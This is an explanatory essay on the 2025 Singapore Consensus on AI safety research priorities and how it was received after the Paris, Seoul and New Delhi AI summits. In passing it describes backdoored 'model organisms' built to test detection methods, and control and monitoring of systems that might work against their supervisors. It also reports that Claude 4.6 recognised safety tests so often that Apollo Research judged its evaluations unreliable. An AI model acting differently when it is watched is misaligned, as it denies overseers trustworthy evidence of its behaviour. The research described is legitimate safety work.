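# How the 2025 Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Research Was Received after the Paris AI Action Summit

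## What happened in Paris and what Singapore published

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a report on which technical problems researchers should tackle to make AI safer. It covers methods for measuring, building and supervising AI systems so that they behave as intended, but not laws or policy. The report came out of a one-day meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025 and was published on 8 May. An updated edition followed in July 2026.

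The Singapore Consensus appeared three months after the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments that many AI safety researchers regarded as a setback, and commentators compared the two. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the governments dropped and kept in Paris, and on what about a hundred scientists and officials then agreed on in Singapore.

### From "safety" to "action"

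Paris was the third summit in a series. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, inviting few guests and focusing on the dangers of the most capable AI models. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, whether deliberate or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. According to ministers' statements to the UK Parliament, the hosts also announced a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. It became the International AI Safety Report.

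The agenda widened a little in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which Australia's industry department reproduces. Ministers from a larger group of countries described two severe risks: a model that helps non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit for the thresholds at which such risks become severe.

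Sixteen companies made a parallel promise, recorded in AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By the French summit, each would publish a safety framework defining thresholds of intolerable risk and explaining how the company would stay below them. If a company could not keep a model below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model.

France inherited a list of tasks for the summit but also had other plans. In *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli described the new name as the clearest sign of the change, because "action" meant the adoption of AI. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Bletchley had capped attendance at 100 people. President Emmanuel Macron also announced €109 billion of investment there.

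The summit's final text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, is short. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists six priorities, which include narrowing digital divides, encouraging innovation without market concentration, making AI good for jobs and environmentally sustainable, and making it "safe, secure and trustworthy," among other qualities. The concrete measures are a platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories on work, and an observatory on energy use. In a brief paragraph on safety near the end, the signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they promise there to keep addressing is the risk to information integrity. The text sets no thresholds and does not mention weapons, loss of human control over AI, or the International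 AI Safety Report.

The Canadian list of signatories includes 58 countries, including China, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission, though published counts differ slightly. Of the 29 parties to the Bletchley Declaration, 23 signed in Paris, all except Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Two refusals

Britain's stated complaint was that the declaration did too little. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it did not provide enough "practical clarity on global governance" and failed to address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a question in the House of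 Lords, gave the same reason in nearly the same words, and added that Britain had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The government's explanation is thin, but its refusal to sign should not be counted as a vote against safety.

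The United States gave no reason on the day. Reuters reported that it "did not immediately explain", and the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reported that it declined to. The available statement in the government's own words is Vice President JD Vance's speech, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company.

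Others have had to guess how that outlook led the US not to sign the statement. CSIS relayed reports that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk cited a *Times* report that the US had stipulated that the statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final text omits existential risk but keeps the other two, so if the *Times* was right, the US got one of its three demands and still did not sign.

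### What became of the safety items

The International AI Safety Report came out on time, about a week before the summit. More than 30 governments backed it, and around 100 scientists were involved. It reviews the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks). One of its themes is an "evidence dilemma", which *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) took up three months later. Governments that act early on an emerging risk may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for clear evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to act.

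The summit gave the report little attention. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers relegated discussion of it to a back room. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet recalled in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Bengio spent the week at side events.

According to an account published by CSIS, many of the signatory companies had met their commitments, but none presented a framework at the event. They used the stage to show new products instead. Other organisations hurriedly set up sessions on the frameworks in hotels around the city.

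The companies' record of keeping their word is mixed. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, graded the frameworks and gave its highest mark, a B-minus, to Anthropic. In its press release, published in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group criticized every company for vague risk thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By then, the number of signatories had grown from sixteen to twenty. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI, the French developer whose success the hosts had celebrated at the summit.

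### Retreat or rebalancing

The two RUSI commentaries are the fullest statements of the view that Paris was a retreat. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the organisers had "excised" risk from the discussion, and admitted underestimating how fast political priorities were moving. Campos and Touzet called the summit a "setback for global AI risk management" and feared an "AI safety winter", a period in which governments lose interest while the technology speeds up. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Campos are both listed as contributors to the Singapore document, so neither commentary comes from a neutral observer. But some in the industry agreed with them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called Paris a "missed opportunity".

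Others were pleased. An unsigned commentary on the site of eTrade for all, a partnership of international organisations that works on digital trade, describes the summit as "a leap forward", away from speculative long-term risks and towards jobs, innovation and the public good. Its reading of the safety paragraph is the same as the pessimists', and it explains that in diplomatic language, to "note" a commitment falls just short of ignoring it. The two camps mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether the risks are speculative. Spending a two-day summit on labour markets and monopolies is sensible if catastrophic harm from AI is remote, but looks negligent if that harm could arrive within a few years, as several heads of AI companies were then predicting.

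The people who welcomed the change wanted different things from it. John Tasioulas, Ignacio Cofone and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI called the shift away from AI safety "welcome", but their comment is titled *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, saw a "much-needed paradigm shift" in Vance's speech and its promise of growth. The eTrade for all article welcomed the role that the statement gives to the United Nations, which is close to the opposite of what Richards wanted. Jose Miguelito Enriquez, writing in March for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cared less about the subject matter than about the signatures, and saw "a glimmer of hope for multilateralism" in the fact that most participants signed in spite of Washington.

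The statement supports the pessimists on the narrow point, since ministers in Seoul had asked for thresholds and the leaders in Paris produced none. It is also unclear whether present-day harms gained the attention that catastrophic risks lost. Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted" as well, and a network of observatories is a weak labour policy. But the retreat was in diplomatic attention, as the scientific report and many of the frameworks did exist.

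Both RUSI pieces also proposed ways to address the problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted safety to have a dedicated process, close to technical experts, and thought a country on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, might act as a bridge. Campos and Touzet cited the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear energy, where scientists from rival blocs shared technical knowledge at the height of the Cold War, which opened a channel for diplomacy.

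### The Singapore meeting and its document

Singapore had signed the Paris statement and used the summit to launch its own initiatives on the joint testing of AI systems. On 26 April it held the "International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety", part of the Singapore Conference on AI series. According to Song and colleagues, more than 100 people from 11 countries took part.

Before the meeting, an Expert Planning Committee of eight prepared a consultation draft. Its members were Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Montreal institute Mila, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI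 institute. The draft went to every participant and was revised several times based on written and in-person comments. The final document came out twelve days after the meeting.

"Consensus" is therefore a fairly loose term here. Song and colleagues describe the result as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". They mention no vote, and the contributors took part as individuals, without committing their employers. Governments had signed a text in Paris, whereas participants in Singapore commented on a draft until its editors judged that it reflected the participants' views. The organisers' page, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), calls it a "living document" and invites further views.

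The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, not policy. It groups the research into three areas based on "defence in depth", an engineering term for using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not lead straight to disaster.

Risk assessment comes first. It estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A typical method is the "uplift study", in which researchers set people a task, such as planning a cyberattack, and measure how much better those with the AI system do than those without it. Some AI companies have run such tests on the planning of biological attacks. If the uplift is large, the model may have crossed a threshold that requires safeguards before release.

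The second area, development, follows the usual steps of safety engineering: specify what the system should do, build it, and verify that it does that. Verification is difficult when a fault is rare or hidden. One approach is to use a "model organism", a term from biology, where researchers give mice a disease to test a treatment. AI researchers can similarly train a model with a deliberate flaw, such as a "backdoor" that causes harmful behaviour only when a particular trigger appears, and then check whether a safety method detects the flaw they know is there.

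Control, the third area, concerns systems already in use. It includes off-switches and output filters. For example, a company with a chatbot can add a second program that checks each reply and blocks unsafe ones before they reach the user. Such a filter can count as control or as development, depending on where one draws the edge of "the system", and the Singapore Consensus accepts this overlap. The area also extends to harder problems, such as supervising very powerful systems that may work against their supervisors, and to society's ability to recover from accidents.

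All three share the idea of "areas of mutual interest", which is the closest the document comes to a theory of how rivals might cooperate. Song and colleagues use the term for research and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest, because some safety advances give their owner almost no competitive edge, while an accident anywhere hurts everyone. Boeing and Airbus, for example, are competitors but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards. The first example for AI is carefully defined risk thresholds, which were present at Seoul but missing at Paris, and which the document treats as a research question. Another is warning others when a company or country finds that a new system could help criminals worldwide.

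The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model, rather than just testing for them, could be too sensitive to share. Its aviation comparison has a further weakness, which it does not discuss. Boeing and Airbus cooperate under regulators who can ground their aircraft, and AI developers in May 2025 had no closely comparable regulators.

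## The claim that Singapore revived AI safety after Paris

On 8 May 2025, the day the Singapore Consensus came out, Pascale Davies of Euronews presented it as a response to the Paris summit in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*. She noted that the February summit had divided governments, and wrote that Singapore had held its own conference rather than wait for the next summit, in India. The argument came from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He told Euronews that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore's government "was clever to say yes, there is an agreement".

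Tegmark thought the agreement rested on self-interest. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had sent people to Singapore because they wanted to share their safety concerns, which they could do without giving away their "secret sauce". Rival governments did not want "nuclear blow-ups" in each other's countries. It is unclear who made this last remark, because Euronews credits it to Tegmark in the text and to Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, in a display quotation. Xue called the document "a promising sign that the global community is coming together" in "an era of geopolitical fragmentation".

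Both argued, roughly, that Singapore had revived AI safety, though neither used the word "revived". In their view, agreement had survived Paris, and Singapore had made it visible again before the next summit. But governments' attention had declined in Paris, so a revival would have to include governments becoming more attentive again.

### The organisers' view

Davies introduced Tegmark as a "contributor to the Singapore report", which is accurate but understates his role. Tegmark and Xue both sat on the eight-member committee that planned the meeting, and Song and colleagues also name Tegmark as one of five writing coordinators. Davies quoted nobody else on the document, so readers heard the idea that Singapore had corrected Paris only from people who had organised the Singapore meeting.

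Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had called on countries not to sign the Paris declaration, according to CSIS, because it found the text vague and unambitious. The missing signatures made the summit look divided. *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides by Ali Knott of Victoria University of Wellington, records Tegmark's complaint that the declaration "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" reached at Bletchley on smarter-than-human AI. Tegmark therefore already believed in February that a consensus existed, and in May he could also cite the Singapore Consensus.

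Tegmark may still be right, since an organiser is well placed to know who came to a meeting and what they argued about. But he had wanted this result, and the same account would be more convincing from someone who went to Singapore expecting a row and did not find one. There may have been no such person there, because a researcher who thinks the whole field is misguided is unlikely to attend an "International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety".

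### Governments and researchers

Tegmark's sentence depends on the word "people" covering both the governments in Paris and the individual researchers in Singapore.

Euronews blurred this difference by reporting that "leaders from 11 countries, including the US, China, and the EU" had attended. In a story about summits, most readers will take "leaders" to mean presidents and ministers. Song and colleagues mention only "participants from 11 countries", and The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* refers to "experts from eleven countries". *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site by staff of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, likewise counts "over 100 AI experts", including policymakers and "private sector leaders".

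Some officials did take part. The list of contributors has three people from Britain's AI institute, two each from the Japanese and South Korean ones, and one from the EU's AI Office, but nobody from the US federal government. The Americans on it work for universities, companies, think tanks and nonprofits, and the only American government body listed is New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation. This is a serious gap in the argument, because the Paris summit had put the US position most in doubt.

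Davies's explanation of the refusals has a similar problem, because it fits the British refusal but not the American one. The May article described the declaration as "devoid of any meaning" in the eyes of experts, and said that countries had cited this as their reason for not signing, "as opposed to their being against AI safety". The phrase comes from Davies (2025), *'Devoid of any meaning'*, a collection of reactions from experts at the Paris summit. It is a blunt but fair paraphrase of the British complaint. However, the Law Gazette thought that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", and Vice President Vance's remarks about "hand-wringing" make it hard to count the American refusal as neutral on safety.

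Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary gives nearly the opposite reading to Tegmark's. He wrote that Paris had "revealed deep fractures in international AI governance", which would make the impression of disagreement correct. Ó hÉigeartaigh also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and the two views are compatible if the fractures lie between governments and the agreement is among researchers. A government can pay for research on off-switches and still oppose every proposed safety law. The introduction to the Singapore Consensus also makes its case in terms that suited the mood in Paris and that Vance could probably have accepted, arguing that safety lets people "embrace AI with confidence" and gives "maximal space for innovation".

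Xue's statement is better supported than Tegmark's. "Global community" is generous for 11 countries, when 58 had signed in Paris. But "promising sign" seems about right, because staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta put their names to the same list of problems as scientists from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences while their governments were treating AI as a contest. The list includes ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

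### Singapore's own account

Singapore's government did not present the meeting to participants as an attempt to repair the damage from Paris. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, opened the meeting on 26 April. The published text of her speech, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (Teo, 2025), mentions the Paris summit once, as the place where the International AI Safety Report was launched, and does not mention a setback or a split.

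Teo presented the meeting as the second in a series. The first Singapore Conference on AI, in December 2023, had drawn up 12 questions about the future of AI, many of them on governance and safety. The second would build on those questions and on the International AI Safety Report, and "move from questions to action". The date can also be explained by the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the largest conferences in machine learning, which was held in Singapore that week with some 8,500 participants. Many of the people Singapore wanted at its own meeting were already there, and Teo said it made sense to organise a week of AI research events around the conference.

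The reasons Teo gave for Singapore's interest also predated the Paris summit. The country does not make the most advanced chips or models, but it has long kept high standards in aviation, healthcare and finance, and it published its first framework for governing AI in 2019. Teo thought AI lacked a mature science of safety to base such standards on, and a way for research to reach policymakers. She hoped the day's work would feed into a meeting of digital ministers a month later.

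A host's opening speech is weak evidence of motive. Singapore had signed the Paris statement and had no reason to insult France, and Tegmark may have heard franker things in private. Singapore's conduct at the summit is better evidence. On the summit's last day, MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) presented three initiatives. The first was a pilot scheme to pair companies that use generative AI with firms that test it. The second was a report with Japan on whether models' safeguards hold up outside English, for which experts had tested models in ten languages, from Cantonese to Kiswahili, on requests involving crime, privacy and similar harms. The third was the results of an exercise in which more than 50 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries had probed four language models for cultural bias. The ministry said the Paris summit had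 "built on the advances made" at Bletchley and Seoul. Singapore therefore treated Paris as a good place to announce safety work, and continued that work in April.

The projects announced in Paris were about testing existing AI products for familiar faults. The Singapore Consensus covers those faults, but it also covers systems that might escape human control, which neither the Paris declaration nor Singapore's own announcements there had addressed. This was the one real change between February and April, so if any part of the safety agenda was revived in April, it was the concern about losing control of AI.

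### A different backdrop

ZDNET's *100 Leading AI Scientists Map Route to More 'Trustworthy, Reliable, Secure' AI* (2025), published on 11 May, discusses the Singapore Consensus in the context of AI companies' growing secrecy and never mentions the Paris summit. ZDNET reported that OpenAI and Google had been disclosing less about their models, so the public knew "less and less about how the work is conducted". The debate usually focuses on what governments should do, but ZDNET considered researchers' choices just as important.

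This framing fits some of the text well. The Singapore Consensus calls for research into "secure infrastructure" that would let outsiders evaluate a model thoroughly without exposing the developer's intellectual property or making the model easier to steal. ZDNET highlighted that passage and the introduction's warning that safety research needs faster investment to keep up with commercial development. Both passages are about the balance between companies and everyone else, and have little to do with the Paris summit.

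The two articles differ most over the companies. Tegmark took their presence in Singapore as proof of goodwill and presented their ability to keep secrets as an advantage, while ZDNET treated that secrecy as the problem. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had staff among the contributors, but the Singapore Consensus does not oblige either company to publish anything, so a ZDNET reader would have had reason to ask what it required them to give up.

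### The summit in New Delhi

Tegmark also told Euronews that he was "feeling much more optimistic about the next summit now than after Paris". He hoped that by then governments would treat AI like biotechnology, where countries have safety standards and new drugs must pass trials. The next summit, in India, is the best available measure of how much official attention AI safety had regained, although nobody could expect a one-day scientific meeting to set the agenda of a summit that India was planning around development.

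The AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has 89 endorsements, including those of China and of the United Kingdom and the United States, which had both refused to sign in Paris. The signatures therefore no longer showed a disagreement, but the text does not contain the word "safety". The Paris statement had called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", which the New Delhi declaration changed to "secure, trustworthy and robust". Its section on the subject recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of testing tools. The declaration is fairly short and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

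The two facts are probably connected, because a less demanding text is easier to sign. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggested that the American signature might show some openness to non-binding cooperation. But at the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

AI companies also made new promises. According to Beatrice Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026), the two main ones were to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. In *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, called these promises a retreat from those that companies had made in Seoul. It also noted that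 the New Delhi Declaration left out frontier AI (the most capable models) and its risks.

The day before the summit opened, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026), with a covering letter signed by Tegmark and the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre. The institute asked countries to commit to measures against large-scale risks, including loss of control and AI helping people make weapons, to obtain matching safety guarantees from developers, and to build the capacity to audit AI systems used within their borders. The declaration contains none of these commitments. Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy and another contributor to the Singapore Consensus, told Fortune that risks such as loss of control "were discussed in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but were missing from the official outcome.

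Stuart Russell, who had planned the Singapore meeting with Tegmark, was milder. In *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026), an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today, he called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and said that what mattered most was "that there are any commitments at all". He wanted countries to turn them into binding law. His praise was faint, and the summit he described seems to fall short of the one Tegmark had looked forward to.

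Safety did get some attention on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had promised in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the summit would showcase the report, and Bengio did present it there. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) describes a session on 20 February at which ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and the head of the OECD discussed how countries might report AI incidents to each other. At the same session, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for a slowdown in the race towards superintelligence. But the group behind the session, AI Safety Connect, had held its first gathering at the Paris summit. Safety was actively discussed on the sidelines in both years and did not make it into the main text of either summit.

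Teo offered an explanation on another panel that day (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). She said ministers in Southeast Asia are upset about AI-generated images that harm their constituents, and increasingly have reason to worry about cyberattacks. If discussions start with anything that feels "too theoretical", she warned, "we risk losing my colleagues' attention". Teo, whose government had sponsored the Singapore Consensus, advised building cooperation on present harms first, which would leave loss of control for later.

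Teo also said that Singapore would hold a second scientific exchange to update the research priorities, and expected systems made of many interacting AI agents to feature prominently. The exchange took place in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a steering committee of fourteen, including Tegmark and the other seven members of the original planning committee. Governments are due to hold their next summit in Geneva in 2027. Singapore now runs something like the dedicated process that Ó hÉigeartaigh had asked for after Paris, but it runs alongside the summits, which have so far continued without it.

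## The objection that it binds no one and leaves out governance

A company or government that ignores the Singapore Consensus breaks no law or promise. The 2025 edition also contains little about who should govern AI, or how. These two complaints have different remedies, since a signed pledge would only create a duty and a chapter on regulators would only explain governance.

Both complaints rest on the document's text, so neither depends on a named critic. The 2025 edition has contributors rather than signatories, and it sets no penalty for ignoring its priorities. Even the voluntary promises made in Seoul went further, since they at least committed the companies that made them.

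Song and colleagues explicitly confine themselves to technical research, "excluding AI policy research", and call technical solutions "necessary" but "not sufficient" for the overall safety of AI. They write that the rest depends on "our choices", such as whether to fit those solutions into effective risk management, but they do not say who should make those choices. The Decoder reported that political questions were left out intentionally and did not treat this as a fault.

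The boundary between technical research and governance is not strict, though. Song and colleagues want research on risk thresholds, "red lines", outside audits, and how to build auditing into decisions. They also point out that existing regulations and company policies already require developers to assess risks. The 2025 edition therefore covers many of the instruments a regulator would use, but not the regulator itself. An uplift study, for example, cannot determine how much help for an attacker is too much, who decides, or what happens to a developer that releases the model anyway.

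### The case for leaving policy out

Song and colleagues give no reason for the exclusion where they set out their scope, but their argument about "areas of mutual interest" suggests a plausible one. They draw on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall of Oxford and others. Laboratories in Shanghai and San Francisco can both use a better test of whether a model helps people make weapons. But to say which body should run the test, and with what powers, their researchers would have to take a position on their own governments' policies, which many of them probably could not do in public.

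The summits give this defence some support, since Americans and Chinese were commenting on the same draft in Singapore ten weeks after the American refusal in Paris. But agreement alone is not much of an achievement, as the undemanding New Delhi declaration showed, and it has to be useful to someone afterwards.

The other half of the defence is that research priorities can feed into policy later. Song and colleagues hoped to bring about "meaningful conversations between AI scientists and AI policymakers". In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, staff of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) called the Singapore Consensus "not merely a list of ideas" but a response to the worry that AI is outpacing people's ability to evaluate and govern it. They also thought it fitted the OECD's AI principles, which include transparency and accountability, but those principles are also non-binding,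 so fitting them creates no obligation. The IMDA staff were defending their own agency's work, as two of the document's five writing coordinators came from IMDA.

A better argument for doing the research first is that a rule is only as good as the measurement behind it. Some recent models can recognise a safety test and behave differently because of it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe what happened when Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model's outputs mentioned the testing so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that it behaved as its developers intended. A law requiring developers to pass such tests would have provided little protection.

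### From the scientists to the ministers

Governments had an early chance to take up the Singapore Consensus at a closed-door roundtable on 28 May 2025, twenty days after its publication. Josephine Teo chaired the meeting of ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations, and technical experts presented the document's three research areas. Teo (2025) reported in *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* that participants acknowledged the Singapore Consensus as "an important document to drive future global conversations".

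This polite language resembles how the Paris signatories had "noted" earlier commitments. It is also the host's account of a private meeting, which the participants did not negotiate, and it does not name the countries.

The ministers discussed matters that the scientists had left to them. Teo listed impact assessments, incident reporting and help for small states with fewer resources. Participants also called for joint research by industry and universities, with government funding and incentives to put safety first in development. But Teo's summary contains no funding amounts, deadlines or national commitments.

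The clearest trace of the Singapore Consensus in it is the ministers' agreement, as reported by Teo, that a trusted ecosystem helps citizens "embrace AI with confidence" and leaves "optimal room for business innovation". This closely follows the wording of the scientists' introduction. But IMDA staff helped to coordinate the writing of the Singapore Consensus, so the phrase may have come from the Singapore government originally.

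The Consensus may also affect which research gets funded. The most direct official statement to that effect came a year later, when Teo (2026) said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that Singapore was "encouraged by offers of funding" for the research projects that the scientists had prioritised. However, Teo named no funder, amount or project. She hoped that the projects would take the participants "from dialogue to action", which was still a goal a year after the first meeting had hoped to move "from questions to action".

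Singapore has introduced measures on subjects that the Singapore Consensus also covers, but the Consensus may not have prompted them. In the same speech, Teo described a new scheme to accredit independent companies that test AI systems, which resembles the research on outside audits. But she explained the scheme by saying that businesses want their AI tested and do not know which testers to trust.

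Another candidate is the framework for governing AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that Teo unveiled at Davos in January 2026. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) credits it to IMDA and describes it as non-binding. Any influence may have run from the government to the scientists, whose own work on agents appeared six months later and took account of governance in Singapore and elsewhere.

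The question also came up in New Delhi, where Lee Tiedrich, an adviser to the International AI Safety Report who moderated Teo's panel, mentioned the Singapore Consensus and asked what it looks like to turn science into "tools and practice that people around the world can use". None of Singapore's measures described above is a good answer, because none clearly began with the Singapore Consensus.

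### The 2026 edition moves towards policy

The second scientific exchange ran from 17 to 19 May 2026. According to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, it was meant to update the Singapore Consensus because companies were expected to deploy many more AI agents and people were increasingly misusing AI for scams, sexual images and cyberattacks. More than 100 participants came from 13 countries.

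The list of contributors is relevant to the defence of a narrow scope. The 2025 edition had nobody from China's largest technology companies. In 2026, staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group contributed, as did staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. India's IT ministry and the United Nations Development Programme were also represented. This wider group put their names to a document much closer to policy than the 2025 edition.

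One change is that "societal resilience", formerly a short part of the material on control, became a fourth research area. Bengio and colleagues explain that the growing number of incidents had shown prevention alone was not enough. The new area includes tracking how AI systems spread, responding when something goes wrong, and making the rest of society more resistant to misuse. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders, so that a person who got dangerous instructions from a chatbot would still struggle to obtain the materials.

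A companion report on AI agents covers practical management in more detail. It sets out ten principles, some familiar from computer security. "Least privilege" means giving an agent only the access its task requires, "traceable identity" means being able to find out which agent did what, and "interruptibility" means people can stop an agent. For each principle, the report describes existing governance in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and technical practices from industry. Bengio and colleagues admit that the evidence is uneven. Some principles already have usable tools, while the behaviour of many agents working together is still a subject for research. Responsibility is divided among developers, the businesses that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, and none of them can make an agent safe alone.

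The addition most obviously meant for governments is a guide that sorts the research into seven policy areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mental health, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The entry on child safety is the most useful for judging the objection. Bengio and colleagues consider the science there "comparatively mature". Developers can already filter abuse material out of training data, for instance. They attribute the difficulty to standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can remove. More research would help with the safeguards, but somebody also has to make developers use the methods that already exist.

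Bengio and colleagues nevertheless say that the 2026 edition is "not a policy document", and they still exclude policy research and do not choose a regulator or propose a penalty. But they concede more than the 2025 edition did, now calling technical solutions "far from sufficient" rather than "not sufficient". They write that better methods will not be enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms", and they decline to claim that scientific progress is "even the main bottleneck" in managing risk. Their reason is that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives were too weak to make companies do it.

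This damages the original defence more than most outside criticism could. If developers are not using known remedies, a better list of research topics will not make them start. The complaint about governance has weakened somewhat since 2025, because ministers can now find the part of the guide that concerns their own department. But the document's own contributors now say that voluntary good practice has fallen short, which makes the complaint that it binds no one more serious.

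The new edition also casts some doubt on the idea that rivals could agree only if everyone avoided policy. Contributors from more countries, and from more of the competing companies, accepted a text that calls for accountability and for policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers. Still, a sentence in favour of accountability is much easier to accept than a named inspector with the power to block a product, and nobody has tested whether the group would accept such an inspector.

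### Singapore's proposals of autumn 2026

Singapore's government became bolder in September. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reported Teo's view that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation. Such a regime would include regulators, which the scientists' comparison with Boeing and Airbus left out. On 21 September Prime Minister Lawrence Wong endorsed a joint call, led by Finland and Norway, for control of the most capable AI models. The call urged companies to accept independent evaluation, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider an international institution.

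Five days later, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan spoke to the UN General Assembly. His speech, as quoted by Garekar (2026) in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, was more tentative than that headline suggests. He said that countries should explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention, like the one on climate change, is a broad treaty that establishes principles and institutions that countries can build on. He also saw a possible need for a body to set common technical standards, and cited the agencies that oversee telecommunications and nuclear energy. He thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake.

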